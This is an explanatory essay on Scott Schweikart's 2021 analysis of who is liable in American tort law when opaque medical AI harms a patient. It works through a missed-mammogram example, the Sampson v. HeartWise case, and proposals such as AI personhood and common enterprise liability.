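# Scott J. Schweikart on who is liable when medical AI harms a patient

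## What did Schweikart ask about medical AI, and why is blame hard to assign?

In the United States, a patient harmed by careless medical treatment can sue for malpractice. Malpractice is a kind of negligence, which is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that requires people to pay for harm they wrongfully cause. These rules developed around human defendants such as surgeons and nurses, and the hospitals that employ them. Software now plays a part in many medical decisions. When one of those decisions goes wrong, the patient may face a doctor, a hospital and several software companies, each with a reason to blame the others.

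In *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?* (2021), Scott J. Schweikart asked who should pay when medical AI harms a patient. Schweikart has a law degree and a master's in bioethics, and had practised law in Chicago and worked as an attorney editor at Thomson Reuters. By 2021 he was a senior research associate at the American Medical Association (AMA) and legal editor of its ethics journal, though the article gives his own views, not the AMA's. He wrote it for a University of Minnesota Law School symposium. The symposium announcement, *Law and Policy of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), gave the date as 27 March 2020 and listed civil liability among the panel subjects.

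His answer is that American tort law, as it stands, fits opaque medical AI badly. Many injured patients would lose because they could not prove what caused the injury. He expects the law to adapt through some mix of three changes, which he had already sketched with Hannah Sullivan in 2019: legal personhood for AI systems, shared liability for the companies that build them, and a new standard of care for doctors. (The standard of care is what a reasonable physician with the same training would do in the same circumstances.)

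Schweikart's argument concerns American law and mostly leaves aside the regulation of medical devices, though he notes that federal rules can block some state lawsuits. Most of his examples involve augmented AI, which advises a clinician who makes the decision, rather than autonomous AI, which acts without a clinician. He was writing before there was much case law, and he quotes a 2019 remark by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II that the tort landscape for medical AI was "largely theoretical".

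### What an injured patient has to prove

Tort law compensates victims whose claims succeed, and the prospect of such claims deters carelessness. Schweikart draws on the legal scholars Sara Gerke, Timo Minssen and Glenn Cohen, who argue that the best liability rule depends on what one thinks the problem is. Someone who expects medical AI to injure many patients has reason to keep the present malpractice system for both purposes. But if one thinks AI improves care overall, the worry is that the threat of lawsuits will scare doctors away from useful tools, especially those whose workings they cannot see.

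To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove four elements: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused an injury, and the injury led to damages, meaning losses that a court can compensate.

Causation involves two tests, cause-in-fact and foreseeability. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* gives the example of a patient who has a breast reduction and develops malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia. The case passes the first test because the reaction would not have happened without the operation. The second is in doubt because the complication is rare and doctors cannot always predict it. Schweikart emphasizes this second test, which he calls proximate cause. It requires the conduct and the harm to be connected closely enough that a reasonable person could have foreseen one leading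 to the other.

A treating physician clearly owes the patient a duty, though it is less clear whether a distant software company does, and an injured patient clearly has losses. AI mostly complicates proving breach and causation.

### Overriding the machine, or following it

Schweikart opens with two situations. In the first, an AI system recommends a treatment, but an experienced physician thinks a different one would be more prudent. In the second, the physician follows the recommendation, it turns out to be wrong, and the patient is hurt.

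Software might recommend a lower dose of a blood thinner than the doctor would have chosen. If the doctor keeps to the higher dose and the patient bleeds, the patient's lawyer will cite the recommendation to the jury. If the doctor accepts the lower dose and the patient has a stroke, the lawyer will ask why a trained physician deferred to a program. Whether either choice fell below the standard of care depends on how much reason the doctor had to trust the recommendation, and the doctor usually cannot see how the software reached it. Schweikart quotes the lawyers Danny Tobey and Allie Cohen on this dilemma: "Is the machine malfunctioning or is it seeing further?"

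Schweikart thinks blame is no easier to assign when AI only advises the doctor, as most medical AI does. With a fully autonomous system, one could at least tell which decisions the AI made, but an augmented system works within the doctor's own practice, so a court has to separate the AI's part in a decision from the doctor's.

### Reasons that nobody can read

Schweikart's term for the difficulty comes from Price's *Black-Box Medicine* (2015). Black-box medicine relies on opaque computer models for decisions about health care. Such a model picks up relationships among dozens or thousands of variables, and nobody can explicitly understand these relationships or, sometimes, even write them down. Price distinguished this opacity from secrecy, since the way developers build these models makes them opaque to everyone, and the developers need not be hiding anything.

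Schweikart's example is Deep Patient, a system from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Patient*, trained a three-layer neural network on the records of about 700,000 patients. They coded the records using about 41,000 possible descriptors, which covered diagnoses, drugs, procedures, lab tests and the topics of doctors' notes. The training procedure blanked out entries at random and adjusted the network to fill them in as accurately as possible. The network reduced each patient's record to 500 numbers. A second set of programs, trained on 200,000 other patients, used those numbers to estimate the probability of each of 78 diseases. The system predicted the next year's diagnoses for 76,214 further patients better than programs that used the raw records or simpler summaries of them.

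No one chose what the 500 numbers should stand for. Each combines many entries that the network has transformed three times, so the numbers don't give a doctor a medical reason for a patient's high liver cancer score. Schweikart, relying on a magazine article, calls the system "incredibly good" at predicting disease. That is a little generous, since Miotto and colleagues compared it with other statistical methods and not with physicians, but the system is still a good example of the opacity he describes.

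A patient who alleges a breach has to say what was unreasonable about the decision, and one who alleges proximate cause has to say what someone should have foreseen. Both are hard to do if even the system's builders cannot reconstruct how it got from the patient's record to the recommendation.

In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) argued that doctors and hospitals are badly placed to judge whether an algorithm is accurate but can look into the developer's expertise and ask whether outsiders have validated the product. A court could therefore fault a hospital for how it chose a system without anyone having to explain the system's output.

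### Many makers, and the data they use

How companies build AI adds to the difficulty. Schweikart borrows four features of AI development from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, two of which have confusingly similar names:

- Discreetness: the work needs little visible infrastructure, so outsiders may not notice it going on.
- Diffuseness: the people working on a single component may be far away from one another.
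- Discreteness: separate components may come from different places and different times, with nobody consciously coordinating them.
- Opacity: the developer may keep the inner workings secret, and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer them.

By opacity, Scherer's list means that a system's workings may be secret. Price set secrecy aside, and Schweikart does not dwell on the difference. It matters a good deal in a lawsuit, because a judge can order a company to hand over its code and training records but cannot make it produce an explanation it does not have.

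Diffuseness and discreteness trouble Schweikart because responsibility in tort tends to follow control. One company may have written the model, another the software around it, and a third may have supplied the hardware. The hospital or physician who uses the product may also have some control over it. Scherer himself pointed out that this is hardly new, since carmakers have long assembled parts from many suppliers and courts worked out how to divide liability when several parts are defective. The comparison somewhat weakens Schweikart's point about the number of makers, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of having many makers and an opaque product. An engineer can often find the brake part that failed, whereas a wrong recommendation may have no single identifiable component as its cause.

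Errors can also come from the data the system learned from. Schweikart cites a 2019 National Academy of Medicine book, whose contributors reported that in most American medical centres, race and ethnicity were missing or wrong in more than 30 to 40 percent of records. They also warned that developers often work with data that do not represent the population. A model that learned from one group of patients may do badly on another, and a clinician who relies on it will pass the error on.

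Schweikart distinguishes the problem of bad data from opacity. He thinks opacity is inherent in machine learning, so even a careful developer ends up with it. Bad data are a human failure, as when a developer trains the system on poor records or a clinic uses it on patients unlike those in the training set. Negligence law is designed for such cases, where somebody could have done better.

The distinction is less clear than he makes it. The same contributors said that methods for assessing data quality were not standardised and often did not exist, so a patient who alleges careless data work may have no agreed standard to judge it by. Opacity is also partly a design choice. If a developer picks a deep neural network where a simple scoring rule would do nearly as well, a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

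### Is a doctor any less of a black box?

Schweikart also reports an objection to the worry about opacity. The investor Vijay Pande, in *Vijay Pande reads his essay on why we shouldn’t fear AI*, an opinion piece that The New York Times first ran in 2018, argued that human intelligence has always been a black box. A doctor explaining how she reached a diagnosis will mention some of the data, but she could not list every study, mentor, past case and hunch that went into it, and she will not have noticed some influences at all. Pande called AI the more transparent of the two, because engineers can audit it, probe it for gaps in its knowledge and build debugging tools for it.

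Robin Berjon, in *Fear the Black Box*, replied that this rests on a mistaken idea of what an explanation is. A doctor has to retrace her reasoning in meaningful steps that a third party could reproduce, not recount which neurons fired. If she went wrong, a colleague can then point to the step. She can also be expected to defend a surprising conclusion with arguments that would persuade other doctors. With a machine learning system, it can be hard to tell whether a surprising output is brilliant or a bug.

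Berjon's argument is stronger than Pande's when applied to malpractice law. Courts have never needed direct access to a doctor's thoughts. The doctor testifies, the other side cross-examines her, other physicians describe what they would have done, and the jury compares. As Pande would suspect, her account may be partly a story she put together afterwards, but the jury can still make the comparison because it concerns her conduct. An AI system cannot testify, and it has no settled group of peers. In Schweikart's second scenario, even the doctor can explain only that she chose the treatment because the software recommended it, not why the software did so.

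Pande has a point about testing, since engineers can rerun a system on the same patient's record and change one entry at a time to see what shifts the result, which nobody can do to a physician. Berjon acknowledges that doctors accept treatments whose mechanism they do not understand once clinical trials have shown them to be safe and effective, and suggests equally thorough trials for algorithms. Such trials would help a hospital decide what to buy, but they would help less in court because they measure how a system performs across many patients, while a lawsuit concerns one of them.

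The tools Pande expected have arrived only in part. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a research team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, and that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team had described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

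### From Watson to the 2026 clinic

Some of Schweikart's other evidence is now dated. His main example of a working product is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that searched large amounts of cancer literature and data and gave doctors treatment options. To show how common AI had become, he cites surveys from 2015 and 2017 in which 86 percent of healthcare companies said they used it. Those surveys counted organisations, including drug and technology firms, so they are little evidence of what doctors were doing.

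The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) provides better figures, based on answers from 1,692 American physicians in January and early February. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices. The survey report breaks this down into 72 percent who named at least one use of AI in their practice and 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In 2023, 38 percent named a use. The questionnaire has changed since then, so the size of the rise is approximate, but use has clearly increased.

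Much of this use differs from the situations Schweikart imagined. His two scenarios best fit AI-assisted diagnosis, which only 17 percent of doctors reported. The most common use, at 39 percent, is summarising medical research and standards of care, but a doctor who relies on a faulty summary of the standard of care can go just as wrong.

Physicians would like the liability question settled. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31 percent putting them first.

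## Can existing law hold a doctor, hospital or developer liable?

Suppose a woman has a routine mammogram. An AI system reads the image as clear. The radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, looks at the image and agrees, and the hospital sends her home. Eighteen months later, another doctor finds a cancer that has spread and was probably already there when she had the mammogram.

Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, used a similar example, in which a black-box system helps to read a mammogram and suggests a wrong diagnosis. They concluded that current doctrines are not adequate, and Schweikart held the same view in 2021. Griffin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care*, reviewed much the same doctrines and concluded that existing law would probably be enough, with a few variations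 for AI.

The woman can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer, but not the AI system, because American courts do not treat machines as legal persons.

### Could anyone have foreseen the error?

On negligence, Schweikart relies mainly on proximate cause, the foreseeability test, which protects people from liability for harms they could not have prevented. A machine learning system develops its own strategy from past data, and its maker does not know in advance what that strategy will be. If even the maker could not foresee the result, it is hard to argue that a reasonable person would have, so the negligence claim fails for lack of proximate cause.

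The argument comes from Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, which covers many areas of law besides medicine. One of its examples is an imaginary trading program whose designer tells it only to make a profit. The program learns to repost Twitter messages that move share prices, a strategy the designer never had in mind.

If a court asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, Bathaee's argument has little force when a mammogram reader misses a cancer. Nobody could have predicted that the system would miss this particular tumour, but the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all knew that it could miss one and that a missed tumour can grow. The same goes for an example that Schweikart takes from the lawyer Danny Tobey, in which a judge releases a defendant whom a bail algorithm rated low risk, and the defendant commits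 murder. There may be no way to explain the score, but a crime after release is exactly what a judge worries about when setting bail. The argument works better for harms of a kind that nobody thought to test for, such as those caused by a trading program that unexpectedly starts using social media.

A patient who cannot show what went wrong may turn to res ipsa loquitur, the rule that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. A typical case is a sponge left inside a patient after surgery. Schweikart doubts that the rule will help much with AI. He quotes Brandon Jackson, who thought its conditions probably could not be met where the harm is "unexplainable, untraceable, and rare". It is hard to say what usually causes a rare accident. Courts also tend to look for a defendant who had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, but several companies may have built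 a medical AI system that a hospital runs.

The rule fails in the mammogram case for a simpler reason, which also applied before AI. Missed cancers are not rare, and even careful radiologists miss some, so a miss does not by itself suggest negligence.

### Does the patient have to open the black box?

Schweikart concludes that if tort law does not adapt, many claims will fail because causation will be "impossible to demonstrate". He bases this conclusion on foreseeability and does not discuss cause-in-fact separately. The distinction matters because cause-in-fact in the mammogram case is mostly a medical question.

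In the claim against the radiologist, the woman's lawyer can ask other radiologists to read the original image, ideally without telling them what happened to her later. If they testify that any reasonable radiologist would have seen the tumour, the jury has evidence of a breach. A cancer specialist can then testify about cause-in-fact, which is whether treatment eighteen months earlier would probably have changed the outcome. Neither witness needs to know how the AI reached its answer. The radiologist had the same image, and what she should have seen in it does not depend on how the software worked.

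Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) take the same view of breach in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. They write that a court can find a surgeon negligent for following a flawed recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong, and that judges have been reluctant to let doctors blame a guideline or diagnostic software. They also say that there is little formal precedent on AI. The point about causation is therefore an inference from ordinary malpractice law, and a court could disagree.

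Griffin sees causation as more of an obstacle. He says a patient who sues the doctor has to show that the doctor, and not the machine, caused the harm, which juries will struggle to determine. That seems too strict for this example, since an injury can have more than one cause. If a proper look at the image would have led to a biopsy, the radiologist's carelessness delayed the diagnosis, even though the AI was also wrong.

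The woman's position is much worse if the tumour was so faint that no reasonable radiologist would have noticed it, because the radiologist has then done nothing wrong. To win against the developer, she has to show that a properly made system would have flagged the image and that the radiologist would have acted on the flag.

Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, describes an experiment in which medical students used a simulated prescribing system. The researchers warned them that its alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check a drug reference. Compared with having no alerts, correct alerts cut errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent. The result makes it plausible that a correct flag would have changed what happened, although the experiment tested students choosing drugs rather than radiologists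 reading scans.

It is harder to prove that the system should have flagged the image, and here Schweikart's pessimism is more justified. Opacity is only part of the reason. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues that the main challenge for tort law is how widely causation is spread between human conduct and the harm, and that calling AI "unexplainable" can mislead people judging whether existing rules are fit for purpose. One person may have chosen the training images, another may have decided how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it, and a third may have bought the product for a hospital whose patients it did not suit. A lawyer can ask about each of these decisions, but it is difficult to work out which one led to the missed tumour.

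### Is the software a defective product?

Products liability lets a patient recover for harm from a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. Whether it covers software is disputed. In 2019 Sullivan and Schweikart wrote that only the hardware of an AI system would count as a medical device. They reasoned that software merely gives information to a professional, who makes the final decision. Two years later Schweikart treated the question as open. He cited Jessica Allain, who compared AI systems to textbooks and the internet, which are clearly not medical devices. But she also noted that the systems' diagnoses and recommendations plainly affect patients.

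Federal regulators have gone further. By 2021, according to Drabiak, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared more than 350 medical devices that use AI. In 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from the definition of a device, but not software that analyses medical images, such as a mammogram reader. A state court hearing a tort case could use a different definition, but a developer that had submitted its product to the FDA as a device would have some trouble arguing in court that the product is only information.

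Device status could hurt the patient's case. Schweikart quotes the rule on prescription devices from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that rule, a device has a defective design only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it for any class of patients. A mammogram reader that works well for most women would easily pass this test, even if it did badly for women like the plaintiff.

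The ordinary test for a design defect, as Drabiak describes it, suits the patient better. She would have to show that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided it, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that alternative. Her expert might propose more varied training images or a lower threshold for flagging a scan. The developer would reply that a lower threshold also sends more healthy women for biopsies.

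One wrong reading does not prove a defect under either test, since any reader, human or machine, misses some cancers. She needs evidence that this system misses more than it should. An expert can get that evidence without understanding the network, by running it on many scans with known outcomes and comparing the results with those of other systems. But the expert needs access to the software and a suitable set of scans, and must persuade the judge to admit the testimony. Griffin points out that judges look at whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is and whether other scientists accept it. Developers have the advantage on all four, because their scientists are likely to do most of the testing and publishing.

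Schweikart describes a case, Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital, that shows how much the lack of an expert witness can matter. During a prostate operation, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages, and neither the surgical team nor the manufacturer's representative could get it working. The surgeon finished with other equipment, and the patient later suffered lasting complications. The court ruled for the manufacturer before trial. The surgeon's report described the malfunction, but that wasn't enough, because neither the surgeon nor any other expert had given an opinion that the robot was defective.

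### Whom does the developer have to warn?

The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the physician, who can weigh the risks and explain them to the patient. Sullivan and Schweikart wrote that this doctrine prevents an injured patient from suing a manufacturer directly, and the 2021 article repeats the claim by quoting Allain.

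That is too broad, because the learned intermediary doctrine mainly concerns failure to warn. Suppose the developer knew that its system was unreliable on dense breast tissue and told the radiologist so. The patient cannot then sue the company for failing to warn her directly. She can sue if the company didn't tell the radiologist or described the problem only vaguely. She can also sue over a defective design or a manufacturing fault, whatever the radiologist knew. Schweikart's article also describes the doctrine more accurately, as one that may protect manufacturers from failure-to-warn claims about risks they have disclosed to the physician.

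He adds that telemedicine weakens the case for the doctrine. If a doctor's only contact with a patient after writing the prescription is through online messages, the doctor offers little protection, and the warning starts to resemble a label.

At least one state has widened the duty to warn. In Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Griffin recounts that the patient, who was heavier than the manufacturer recommended, suffered a torn rectal wall during the surgeon's first unsupervised robotic prostate operation. The manufacturer now has to warn a second professional party but still does not have to warn the patient, so the ruling looks more modest than it did to a commentator Griffin quotes, who thought it seemed to "destroy" the learned intermediary doctrine. The change could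 still be useful for AI. The hospital usually chooses the software and decides which patients' scans go through it, so it can do more than one radiologist can with a warning that the system does not suit some of them.

### The hospital's control over the AI, and its own duties

If the radiologist is an employee and was negligent, the hospital is vicariously liable, just as it would be if no AI were involved. Schweikart considers whether a hospital could also be liable for the AI's mistake, as if the system were an employee or agent.

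Schweikart thinks vicarious liability depends on control, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs on the theory that it can supervise the employee. A simple machine is a tool, and the people who use it are responsible for it. He cites Mark Chinen, who compared a completely autonomous machine to an employee who goes off on a personal errand. The employer is not liable for harm the employee causes on that errand. Schweikart concludes that vicarious liability becomes impossible if a court decides that the AI is fully autonomous, or that its designers control it and the hospital does not.

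Oddly, this would let a hospital reduce its liability by supervising its software less. But the hospital still decides whether to buy an autonomous system, which patients to use it on and when to switch it off. A patient can sue over those decisions without treating the AI as an employee.

Sullivan and Schweikart gave this kind of claim one sentence in 2019, mentioning that hospitals can be negligent in failing to maintain adequate equipment, and the 2021 article barely develops it. Drabiak goes further, explaining that a hospital owes four duties directly to its patients and cannot delegate them: to keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, to select and retain competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care. For the mammogram system, this could mean checking its accuracy on the hospital's own patients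 before relying on it, training the radiologists, and watching for a rise in missed cancers after a software update.

A hospital could hardly claim not to know that such software goes wrong. Drabiak cites a survey of 29 chief medical officers about decision-support software, in which only two reported no malfunctions. Thirty-eight percent found errors four or more times a year, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that their institution would catch errors before they reached users.

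Patients have already brought claims of this type over surgical robots. In one that Griffin mentions, the patient alleged that a hospital that owned a knee-surgery robot had failed in its duty as owner to maintain it properly. Hashimoto and colleagues think a hospital could be in breach if it fails to install necessary updates or keeps using a system that performs poorly.

The proof would come largely from the hospital's records. The woman would have to show that a reasonable check would have revealed the problem before her scan, and that the hospital would then have stopped using the system or had someone read the images more carefully. This may well be a better route for an injured patient than vicarious liability for the AI, and by leaving it out, Schweikart makes existing law look bleaker than it is.

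### Should the radiologist have mentioned the AI?

Doctors must give patients the material information about a proposed treatment, including its risks, benefits and alternatives. In some states that means whatever a reasonable physician would disclose, and in others whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant. Schweikart takes from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen three types of case in which AI could lead to a claim:

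- Provider experience: a doctor keeps quiet about the AI to hide a lack of experience. A general radiologist might depend on it to work at the level of a breast specialist.
- Substitute physicians: the patient does not know that AI did part of the doctor's job. A surgeon might perform an operation herself but let the software choose the technique.
- Financial conflicts of interest: the doctor has an undisclosed financial interest in the AI.

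Cohen does not think doctors generally have to disclose that they use AI. According to Drabiak, he reasons that a software recommendation is one of many steps in a doctor's thinking, and patients do not expect to hear about every step. Other scholars reply that many patients are wary of medical decisions by algorithm, which suggests they would consider the information significant. Drabiak leans towards disclosure where an opaque system supplements or replaces the doctor's judgment.

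The mammogram patient would probably lose on this claim even in a state that required disclosure. She would have to show that she would have asked for another reading if she had known about the AI, and that this reading would have found the cancer.

### A heart screening in Alabama

On 26 May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in a case with a similar set of defendants. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* summarises the decision, and FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* reproduces it at length. Joshua Sampson was 29 and had recently lost his father to a congenital heart defect. He went to a clinic that used a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. The report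 put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner essentially told him he had a clean bill of health. Less than three weeks later, he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before his death.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, wrote that the developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement was only one of several reasons, and those reasons applied only to the negligence claim.

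The court relied on the licence to decide who was responsible for what. Under it, HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and use accurate protocols, while the doctors were responsible for diagnosis. But the widow had not alleged, and had no evidence, that HeartWise got the data or the protocols wrong. She also had not pleaded that the program was negligently designed. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise and blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program meant for people in their fifties. Her complaints were about medical care, and in Alabama such complaints come under a malpractice statute that she conceded did not apply to HeartWise.

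The opinion describes software that applied fixed protocols, not AI, so it cannot settle how a court would treat a black box, but it bears on Schweikart's argument about foreseeability. The judges agreed with the widow that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and they did not ask whether anyone could have predicted the particular mistake. Her negligence claim against HeartWise failed because she had accused the company of errors that were the doctors' responsibility. The court would have faced a different question if a patient had pleaded defective design and supported the claim with an expert.

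The court also revived two of her claims. It sent the negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors back to the lower court because those defendants had never asked for judgment on it, so the court did not decide whether they were careless. It also sent back the fraud claim against HeartWise because there was enough evidence that the company's statements about its program had helped persuade Sampson to take the tests.

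Schweikart's survey of legal doctrines does not include fraud, but Griffin discusses a related claim, breach of warranty, for products that do not live up to their advertising. Such a claim could help the woman with the missed cancer. If the developer had advertised how many tumours its system catches, she could compare that figure with the test results and would not have to explain why the system missed hers. She would still have to show that the advertisement was part of why she went to that hospital.

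## Could AI become a legal person, or its makers share liability?

The reforms Schweikart expects could aim to protect injured patients or to reassure doctors who avoid helpful AI, a choice he takes from Gerke, Minssen and Cohen. How well the reforms would work depends partly on which aim is chosen, because a rule that suits one can be poor for the other. If doctors had to pay whenever the software was wrong, every injured patient would have someone to collect from, but many doctors would stop using the software. Doctors could use it freely if nobody had to pay, but patients would then bear the losses.

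Schweikart does not say which problem is bigger. In his conclusion, he assumes society puts injured patients first, and he expects developers and physicians to argue next over who bears more liability. Two of his reforms, AI personhood and common enterprise liability, would change whom the patient can sue.

These proposals matter most to patients who have no good claim now, such as the woman whose cancer was missed, if her tumour was too faint for any reasonable radiologist to notice.

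### Suing the software itself

AI personhood is a legal status that gives an AI system its own duties and lets patients sue it. As Sullivan and Schweikart describe it, the woman would name the mammogram system as the defendant. The system would have to carry insurance, much as doctors do, and the insurer would pay if she won. Because the system itself would be liable, the court would not have to decide whether it was acting for the hospital or the developer, a question that makes vicarious liability awkward to apply.

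Schweikart supports the idea with two comparisons. The first comes from Jason Chung, who thought that AI systems and medical students are similar enough in their authority, tasks and oversight for a court to grant AI legal personhood. This comparison gives little support, because a medical student is a legal person by virtue of being human, whatever tasks she does. Her limited authority and close supervision help explain why a hospital may be liable for her mistakes, so the similarity is a reason to treat AI as a subordinate.

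Having an AI's makers share liability is better than making the AI a legal person. Mark Chinen pointed out that ships and corporations already count as legal persons and take on liabilities, so a legal person need not be human. But a creditor can have a ship sold, and a corporation has assets and acts through people, while an AI that reads mammograms owns nothing. Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, cites Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez, who argue that the reasons for holding corporations responsible do not apply to AI, because AI is not made up of people.

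It is also unclear what the "person" would be. Hundreds of hospitals may run copies of the same system, and the developer may update it every few months. A court would have to decide whether the defendant is the version that read the woman's scan, her hospital's copy or the whole product.

Chinen himself worried about whether machines with legal duties should get legal rights too. Other scholars whom Chan cites object that AI has no self-consciousness and cannot suffer. That objection is weaker against a narrow status created only for lawsuits. Samir Chopra and Laurence White treat legal personhood as just a set of arrangements that makes certain social and economic relationships easier. On that view, a legislature could let patients sue an AI system without giving it any rights.

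### A standard of care for machines

If a patient can sue a machine for negligence, the court must decide what a careful machine would have done. David Vladeck, a law professor who wrote mainly about driverless cars, expected courts to develop a separate standard for machines. He thought the court in the first driverless car case would probably ask whether the car did as well as most other driverless cars could and met its manufacturer's specifications. For the mammogram reader, this would mean comparing its rate of missed cancers with the rates of competing systems and with what the developer promised.

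The test is workable, and applying it doesn't require knowing how the software reached its result. But the woman would need much the same evidence as for a claim that the software was defective, and she would lose if every system on the market would have missed a tumour that faint.

Making AI a legal person would let patients sue the AI itself. But unless the law also stopped requiring them to prove negligence, personhood would do little about the difficulty of proof that led Schweikart to look for reforms.

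### Who funds the insurance, and whom does it protect?

Software has no money, so someone else has to pay its insurance premiums. Vladeck liked personhood partly because a wider group would contribute, including the car's owner. Jessica Allain, who wrote about Watson, proposed a compulsory malpractice policy paid for by the AI's owner. Gerhard Wagner, whom Chan quotes, thought the choice made little difference. If manufacturers pay, they raise their prices and pass the cost on to buyers and users, so the electronic person is "only a conduit".

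Wagner's point makes it unclear what personhood adds. If the benefit comes from the insurance, a legislature could require developers or hospitals to buy it and let patients sue them as they do now.

Personhood could even leave patients worse off. Suppose the woman's losses come to $3 million and the mammogram system's insurance policy pays at most $1 million. If the system is the only party she can sue, $2 million goes unpaid, however much the developer earned from the product. An expert group that advised the European Commission warned in 2019 that giving electronic persons their own funds would effectively cap liability, and that claimants would then try to get past the "electronic veil" to the people behind it. The group concluded that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons or companies are responsible for, and it preferred new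 laws aimed at those persons and companies.

Schweikart recommends the group's report in a footnote as "excellent", but he does not mention that it opposed personhood. He also does not say whether a patient could still sue the developer and the hospital if the AI became a legal person. This second omission is serious because the answer determines whether personhood would give patients another source of compensation or take some away.

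Some people would welcome AI personhood as a shield against liability. Jacob Turner, another scholar in Chan's notes, called it a possible "firewall" between AI and existing legal persons, because developers unsure of their liability for unforeseeable harm might hesitate to release new products. Turner's argument was about developers, but a similar one applies to doctors who hesitate to use AI. But anyone concerned mainly with injured patients has reason to reject personhood because of that same protection.

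### One award, several companies

The second reform keeps people and companies as the defendants and makes it easier to hold them liable. Vladeck started with strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, for a limited group of accidents. He doubted that the manufacturer should bear the whole cost when another company's parts or code might be the real cause. So he proposed common enterprise liability, under which companies that worked to a common end are jointly liable and the court does not have to determine which of them was at fault. Companies qualify if they all helped to design, program or manufacture the product or its components, even if they did not work side by side.

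Schweikart introduces common enterprise liability as an alternative to strict liability, but a legislature could adopt both. Strict liability means the patient doesn't have to prove fault, while common enterprise liability determines which companies have to pay.

The liability is joint and several, so the patient can make any liable company pay all the damages, though she collects the total only once. Suppose a court awards her $1 million. A main developer built the model, a second company wrote the software around it, and a third supplied the training images. Suppose their fair shares of the blame would be 60, 30 and 10 percent, if anyone could work them out.

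| Rule | What the patient can collect | If the main developer is bankrupt and uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the main developer alone | $1 million from the main developer | Nothing |
| Each company pays only its own share | $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Common enterprise, joint and several liability | $1 million from any of them, or from several together | $1 million from the other two |

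Under the last rule, the company that supplied the images might have to pay the full $1 million, although it was responsible for only a tenth of the harm. It would then ask the other two to reimburse it. If nobody can tell how much each contributed, the black-box problem returns as a dispute between the companies, but the patient has already been able to collect her money. The companies could also agree on their shares in a contract before they sell the product. With equal shares, each would bear about $333,000, or if one could not pay, the other two would bear $500,000 each.

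That helps the patient but is hard on small suppliers. Sullivan and Schweikart had quoted Matthew Scherer's concern that it may be unfair to blame a component's designer who worked far away and long before the system was complete.

Vladeck's proposal also stretches the doctrine it borrows, common enterprise liability. Courts developed it in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. In a 1964 case that Chan cites, the defendants had run a single business through "a maze of interrelated companies". The doctrine stops people who act together from hiding behind separate company names. Later courts have accepted that the companies may be separate and distinct corporations, which helps Vladeck. But the firms behind a mammogram reader may be independent businesses that merely buy from one another, and perhaps none of them did anything wrong. A court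 would have to extend the doctrine a long way to cover them, so a legislature could more easily make the change.

### Can a developer guard against what it cannot foresee?

Bathaee, whose argument about foreseeability Schweikart relies on, thought strict liability was a poor solution for black-box AI. Strict liability is meant to make people take precautions, or at least decide how much financial risk to run, but they can do neither if they cannot foresee what the AI will do. Schweikart reports this objection in a footnote to his discussion of liability for the manufacturer alone. It applies equally to a common enterprise if the patient does not have to prove fault, because making more companies liable does not make the AI more predictable.

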